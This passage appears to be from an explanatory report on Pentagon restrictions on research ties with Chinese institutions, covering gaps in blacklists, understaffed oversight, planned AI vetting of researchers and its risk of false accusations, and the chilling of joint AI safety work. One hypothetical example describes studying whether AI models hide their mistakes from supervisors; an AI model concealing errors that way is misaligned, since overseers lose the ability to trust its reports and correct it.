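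The July list also has gaps. It omits Central South's State Key Laboratory of Powder Metallurgy, which had 285 joint papers and more American coauthors than any other Chinese laboratory. It includes another Central South laboratory, but not the university itself. A professor could perhaps still propose a Pentagon project with the powder metallurgy group, unless the group is on another blacklist that officials check.

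The funding ban applies only to the Pentagon, which awarded about 10% of the grant money in the study. The National Science Foundation awarded almost 72%. Stoff and colleagues want Congress to pass the SAFE Research Act, which would extend restrictions to other federal science funding.

### Two overseers and a plan for AI

While the Pentagon was demanding quick answers from universities, its own checks were weak. In May 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General completed its *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025), a classified report that later became public in redacted form. The Pentagon had two people to oversee more than 27,000 research awards, according to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026).

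For about 80% of the Air Force funding transactions that the inspectors sampled, the Pentagon also lacked basic documents that can reveal troubling relationships. The Air Force and DARPA admitted that they had not done a required annual check for researchers in banned talent programs. As a result, universities that honestly reported Chinese partnerships were open to objections that those hiding them might well have escaped.

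When C4ISRNET asked in April 2026 about hiring more staff, a Pentagon official pointed to plans for automated vetting. Michael had ordered the automation in January, along with more spot checks and a shared database of risk reviews, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW-Funded Research*. The Pentagon's AI office is to find tools that can screen researchers and keep monitoring them after an award. Officials promise that the tools will support human reviewers, but decline to disclose the vetting criteria or how they are weighed.

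Software can compare thousands of disclosure forms with the blacklists much faster than two people can, and Stoff supports using it for that. But a program that checked only English names could easily miss a defense laboratory whose English name omits the word "defense." Stoff wants people who know Chinese to check the results.

Using AI can also lead to accusations against the wrong people. A House committee used AI tools for a report on Pentagon-funded research with China. According to C4ISRNET, the report named a Chinese state laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays when the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal money. The report also listed a paper as Pentagon-funded when it only cited Pentagon-funded work.

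Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities compared these errors with the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign during the first Trump administration. Investigators in that campaign treated old affiliations as current and joint authorship as proof of close contact, and prosecutors later dropped many of the charges. An AI system trained on the same publication records could repeat those mistakes on a larger scale. Gisela Perez Kusakawa of the Asian American Scholar Forum fears ethnic profiling, a concern that is hard to dismiss because the criteria are secret.

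### Danger as a question about foreigners

The Pentagon asked universities to assess the exposure of sensitive or export-controlled research, but did not publicly ask whether any of the research was itself hazardous. The October announcement mentioned only relationships, though the letters to the universities are not public and may contain more questions.

Suppose two professors at an audited university each have a Pentagon grant. One works only with American citizens to build an AI system that breaks into hospital networks, and plans to publish the code. The other studies why image-recognition software fails in fog, and shares the work with a colleague at Fudan University. The audit would lead the university to end the second project's foreign partnership, but would give nobody a reason to look at the first project.

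Keeping research away from a rival's military reduces one danger, because a defense laboratory can learn things from a partnership that never appear in a paper, such as which methods failed, how to run the equipment, and what the Americans plan to try next. The fog research could help Chinese drones as well as American ones. But the results of fundamental research are normally public, so Fudan and anyone else who might misuse the research can still read the paper after the partnership ends.

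The Pentagon's threat to withhold money also shows that it can make universities review their research quickly. It could ask them to identify projects that might produce a risky capability and to explain their precautions. Their answers would be harder to check than a list of partners, because people disagree about which software is dangerous, but the Pentagon could add this requirement to its calls for proposals without a new statute.

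### Joint safety research

Some research with Chinese colleagues makes AI safer in both countries. For example, an American professor and a Fudan professor might test whether AI models hide their mistakes from the people supervising them. Under the ban, the Pentagon could not fund this work without a waiver, which the assistant secretary may grant only if it serves American national security. There is a good argument for a waiver, because an accident with Chinese military AI could hurt Americans. It is unclear whether anyone has used this argument successfully.

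With private money, the two professors could work together without breaking the ban. But their joint paper would count against the American professor in Pentagon reviews for five years, and any leading researcher who applied with that professor would have to consider this too. The matrix treats a paper on AI safety the same as one on missile guidance, so a cautious professor might choose another coauthor.

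No good public evidence shows how often this happens, or that the audit ended any joint safety project. The precautionary terminations suggest that some universities cut more ties than the rules required, but those ties could all have been in chemistry or student exchange. C4ISRNET reported that 68% of Chinese-educated authors at a leading AI conference were still in China in 2025, up from about 30% in 2019. That trend began long before the audit and has many possible causes, including better jobs in China.

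Scrutiny by foreign colleagues is more likely to continue than joint research. A Chinese scientist can still read an open American paper, repeat the experiment and publish a criticism, but loses the chance to see the data early, question the design or notice a danger before publication. The universities' reports to the Pentagon presumably identify the relationships they ended and could show whether any involved safety work, but the reports are not public.
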